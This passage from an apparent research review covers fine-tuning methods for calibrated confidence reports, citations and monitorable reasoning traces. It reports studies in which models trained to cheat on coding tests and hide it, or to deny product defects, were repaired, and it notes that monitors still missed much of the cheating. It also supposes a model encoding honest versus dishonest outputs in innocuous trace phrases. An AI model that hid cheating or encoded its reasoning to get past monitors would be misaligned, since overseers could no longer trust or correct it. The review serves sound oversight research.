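In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which any service that accepts prompts and targets can run. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how often the most common one appeared. They converted that share into a confidence score based on how often answers with similar agreement were correct. Each training target contained the most common answer and its score.

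The scores improved on new questions of the same kind. On school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and the chance that it gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one rose from 0.53 to 0.76. After training on three datasets that did not include legal questions, its ECE on legal questions fell from 0.33 to 0.20. On TruthfulQA, its ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18, but the change was not statistically significant. Accuracy stayed about the same throughout.

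The researchers also trained models to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Models trained on this task became no better at giving higher confidence scores to right answers, and models trained to give scores did not become reliably better at comparing questions. Training on both tasks reduced GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on legal questions to 0.15. Llama-3.1-70B, however, was no better at comparing questions after joint training, scoring 0.66, than after training on comparison alone, when it scored 0.69. A developer should therefore train the form of confidence that reviewers will use, and test any other form separately.

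The repeated sampling is costly, but only during training. The finished model writes its answer and score in a single reply.

There is some evidence of transfer between other tasks. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether to answer a question or hand it to someone else. The training labels were only "answer" or "delegate", yet the model's stated confidence also improved. Deciding whether to delegate may be closer to giving a score, because both concern one question at a time. Steyvers and colleagues compared scores with whether the answers were correct, whereas the delegation study compared them with the model's own uncertainty when it answered the same question separately. Stated confidence could come to match that uncertainty without better predicting the model's errors.

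#### A trained report that the model does not volunteer

A model can learn to give good confidence scores when prompted without ever volunteering them. In *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to judge their confidence partway through a trace. They interrupted the trace, had the model give a trial answer, and calculated a confidence from the answer's token probabilities. The training text then continued with the fixed phrase "my confidence in the answer so far is" and the calculated percentage, and the loss covered only the percentage.

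After this training, called ConfSFT, the models predicted the percentage more accurately when given the same phrase. They did not write confidence scores unprompted, as expected, because the loss never trained them to start a report. A developer who wants a model to report confidence by default has to include starting the report in the loss.

ConfSFT also shortened the models' output by 10% to 19% on average, mainly by shortening their reasoning traces, with no significant change in accuracy. Training on shuffled percentages did not shorten the output, so something about the confidence signal caused the change, not just the extra training. The shorter traces kept roughly the same mix of planning, checking and other activities, but a monitor might still learn less from them. Separate experiments have found that training for shorter traces can make them less informative.

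### When a well-formed report is wrong

One objection to all these methods is that they train a model to produce something that looks like a report, which may be well formed and still wrong. The published figures for several of the methods support this objection.

UNIT is the clearest case. Wu and colleagues measured how well its lists separated false claims from true ones, using *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of false claims the model lists and the share of true claims it leaves out. Random listing would score about 50%, and the tuned models scored between 50.5% and 54.7%. For example, a model that listed 29% of its false claims and 21% of its true ones would score 54%, and a reader who checked only the listed claims would miss 71% of the false ones.

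The structured traces in *From Evidence to Judgment* were better but far from reliable. Their labels for individual documents agreed with the reference labels 74% to 87% of the time, so a trace covering five documents would typically contain about one wrong label. In the regulatory study, where close paraphrases counted as matches, training reduced the share of the model's quotations that failed to match the source from 65% to 32%.

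Much of the difference between methods comes from what their training targets measure. UNIT's targets mark claims the model is uncertain about, but a model can be certain of something false. Wu and colleagues found that even the best cut-off on their uncertainty measure would reach only about 62% balanced accuracy, so most of the problem was in the labels before training began. ConfSFT has the same weakness because its percentages come from the model's own probabilities. ConfTuner and Steyvers and colleagues' method both use information about which answers were right, and the trained models' reports became more accurate on most tests.

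The objection is therefore strongest when nobody checks the training targets against the facts. For citations, this means checking whether the quotation supports the answer. The rejection-sampling filters in the contract experiment did not check this.

A trained trace may also be accurate without affecting the answer, though *From Evidence to Judgment* offers some evidence against this. When the researchers added correct document labels and key facts to the prompt, the trace-trained models' grounding and citations improved in every configuration tested, so the models evidently used these notes. This evidence is less direct than cutting or rewording a trace would provide, because the experiment didn't alter the notes the models wrote themselves.

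### Limiting how far the model moves

A developer can also leave the targets bare and try to keep the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. *Replay* mixes examples of earlier behaviour into the new training data. A *drift penalty* adds a cost for departing from the original model:

L = L_task + β · D

where D measures the difference between the two models' predictions on chosen text and β sets the strength of the penalty. Self-distillation, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, trains the model on the predictions of a copy that has seen an example answer.

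A penalty mainly protects the kind of text developers apply it to, as Shi, Kou and Zhou found with replies to general instructions. The same is probably true of replay, so a developer who wants to protect reports would need to include them in the text used for either method. The contract company could ask the original model for quotations, explanations and admissions of ignorance on a few hundred varied prompts, discard the bad responses, and use the rest for replay or the penalty.

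The tests described so far measure general abilities more than reporting. Shenfeld and colleagues checked a few explanations for valid reasoning, but not for faithfulness. FINCH, which limits drift by adjusting the learning rate, was tested on stated confidence, and it seems to have protected accuracy more than calibration.

Mixing reports into the training data can also make reporting worse. When Shi, Wang and colleagues added "I don't know" examples to HotpotQA training, their model began to refuse almost every question in another dataset. A replay set should therefore include both answerable and unanswerable questions of the same style.

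Another drawback of limiting drift is that it preserves bad reports as well as good ones. Keeping the original contract model's nearly constant confidence scores would not help a reviewer, and a strong penalty for departing from its quotations would have worked against the improvement that came with training on verdicts.

### Repairing traces afterwards

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, directly tested how a drift penalty affects reporting. The penalty was part of a method for repairing traces that no longer give a monitor much information. The method uses reinforcement learning to reward traces for being informative about the output that follows, and it needs no correct answers, labels of bad behaviour or feedback from a monitor.

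For each prompt x, the model writes n traces z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for a trace z with output o is

r = (1/|o|) · [log p(o | x, z) − log((1/n) · Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ))]

where |o| is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are two traces and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If the output is equally likely after both traces, the reward is zero, because reading the trace doesn't help to predict it. The method caps the highest rewards within each group, which directs training towards the least informative traces.

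#### What the penalty prevents

A model could earn this reward by inventing a code. It might learn to write one harmless phrase before every honest output and another before every dishonest one, which would make the traces informative without making them readable. The penalty discourages this by limiting changes in what the model outputs after a given trace. It uses the χ² divergence:

χ² = Σₒ p_new(o | x, z)²/p_old(o | x, z) − 1

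If only two outputs are possible and training raises the probability of one from 0.5 to 0.9, the divergence is 0.81/0.5 + 0.01/0.5 − 1 = 0.64. If training raises it from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is about 7.1. Giving an old phrase a new meaning therefore incurs a large penalty. Training strengthens the penalty when the divergence exceeds a set limit and weakens it when the divergence is well below that limit. The model can still write different traces.

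#### Results on damaged models

One experiment used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. Its code passed the visible tests but often failed hidden ones, and its traces showed little sign of the cheating. The table shows percentages before and after repair.

| | Damaged model | Repaired, no penalty | Repaired, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
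| Solutions that cheat | 86.3 | 10.7 | 26.6 |
| Solutions that work | 11.2 | 20.7 | 48.6 |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4 | 54.5 | 37.4 |
| False alarms on other solutions | 2.9 | 20.1 | 3.9 |

With the penalty, the share of all solutions that contained undetected cheating fell from about 85% to 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating. Without the penalty, cheating fell further, but about 69% of the solutions contained no cheating and didn't work, so the model seems to have lost some of its ability to program.

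The penalty was less helpful in a second test, in which a customer-support model had learned to deny product defects. Repair with the penalty reduced explicit denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of relevant replies, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. Repair without the penalty eliminated the denials. The penalty was a disadvantage here because it kept the model close to one that was already dishonest.

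The third test is closest to ordinary commercial training. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces. On a set of science questions, this lowered the traces' score for completeness and readability, as judged by another model, from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Repair recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered 24% of the loss.

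Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models they had not damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from part of a trace whether the reply would be unsafe. However, the traces often became much longer. There is weaker evidence that the traces had more influence on the answers. In the shortened GPT-OSS-120B, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 37% to 42%, but the uncertainty intervals (31–44% and 35–49%) overlap considerably.

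#### Whether this would help after answer-only fine-tuning

None of these models had lost its traces through narrow fine-tuning on answers, and judging by the reward formula, the method would probably work poorly on one that had. If a model leaves every trace empty, all n traces for a prompt are identical, so the output is equally likely after each one, every reward is zero, and there is no training signal. The same happens on easy questions if the model is almost certain to give the same verdict whatever it writes first.

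The reward also doesn't require a trace to contain reasons. A trace that only states the coming verdict would be very informative about the output but would give a reviewer nothing to check. A company whose model has stopped reasoning would first need to restore its traces, for example by retraining it briefly on traces from the original model. The company could have avoided some of that work by leaving the empty trace block out of the loss during fine-tuning, which preserved traces well in two of the four models Twist and colleagues tested.
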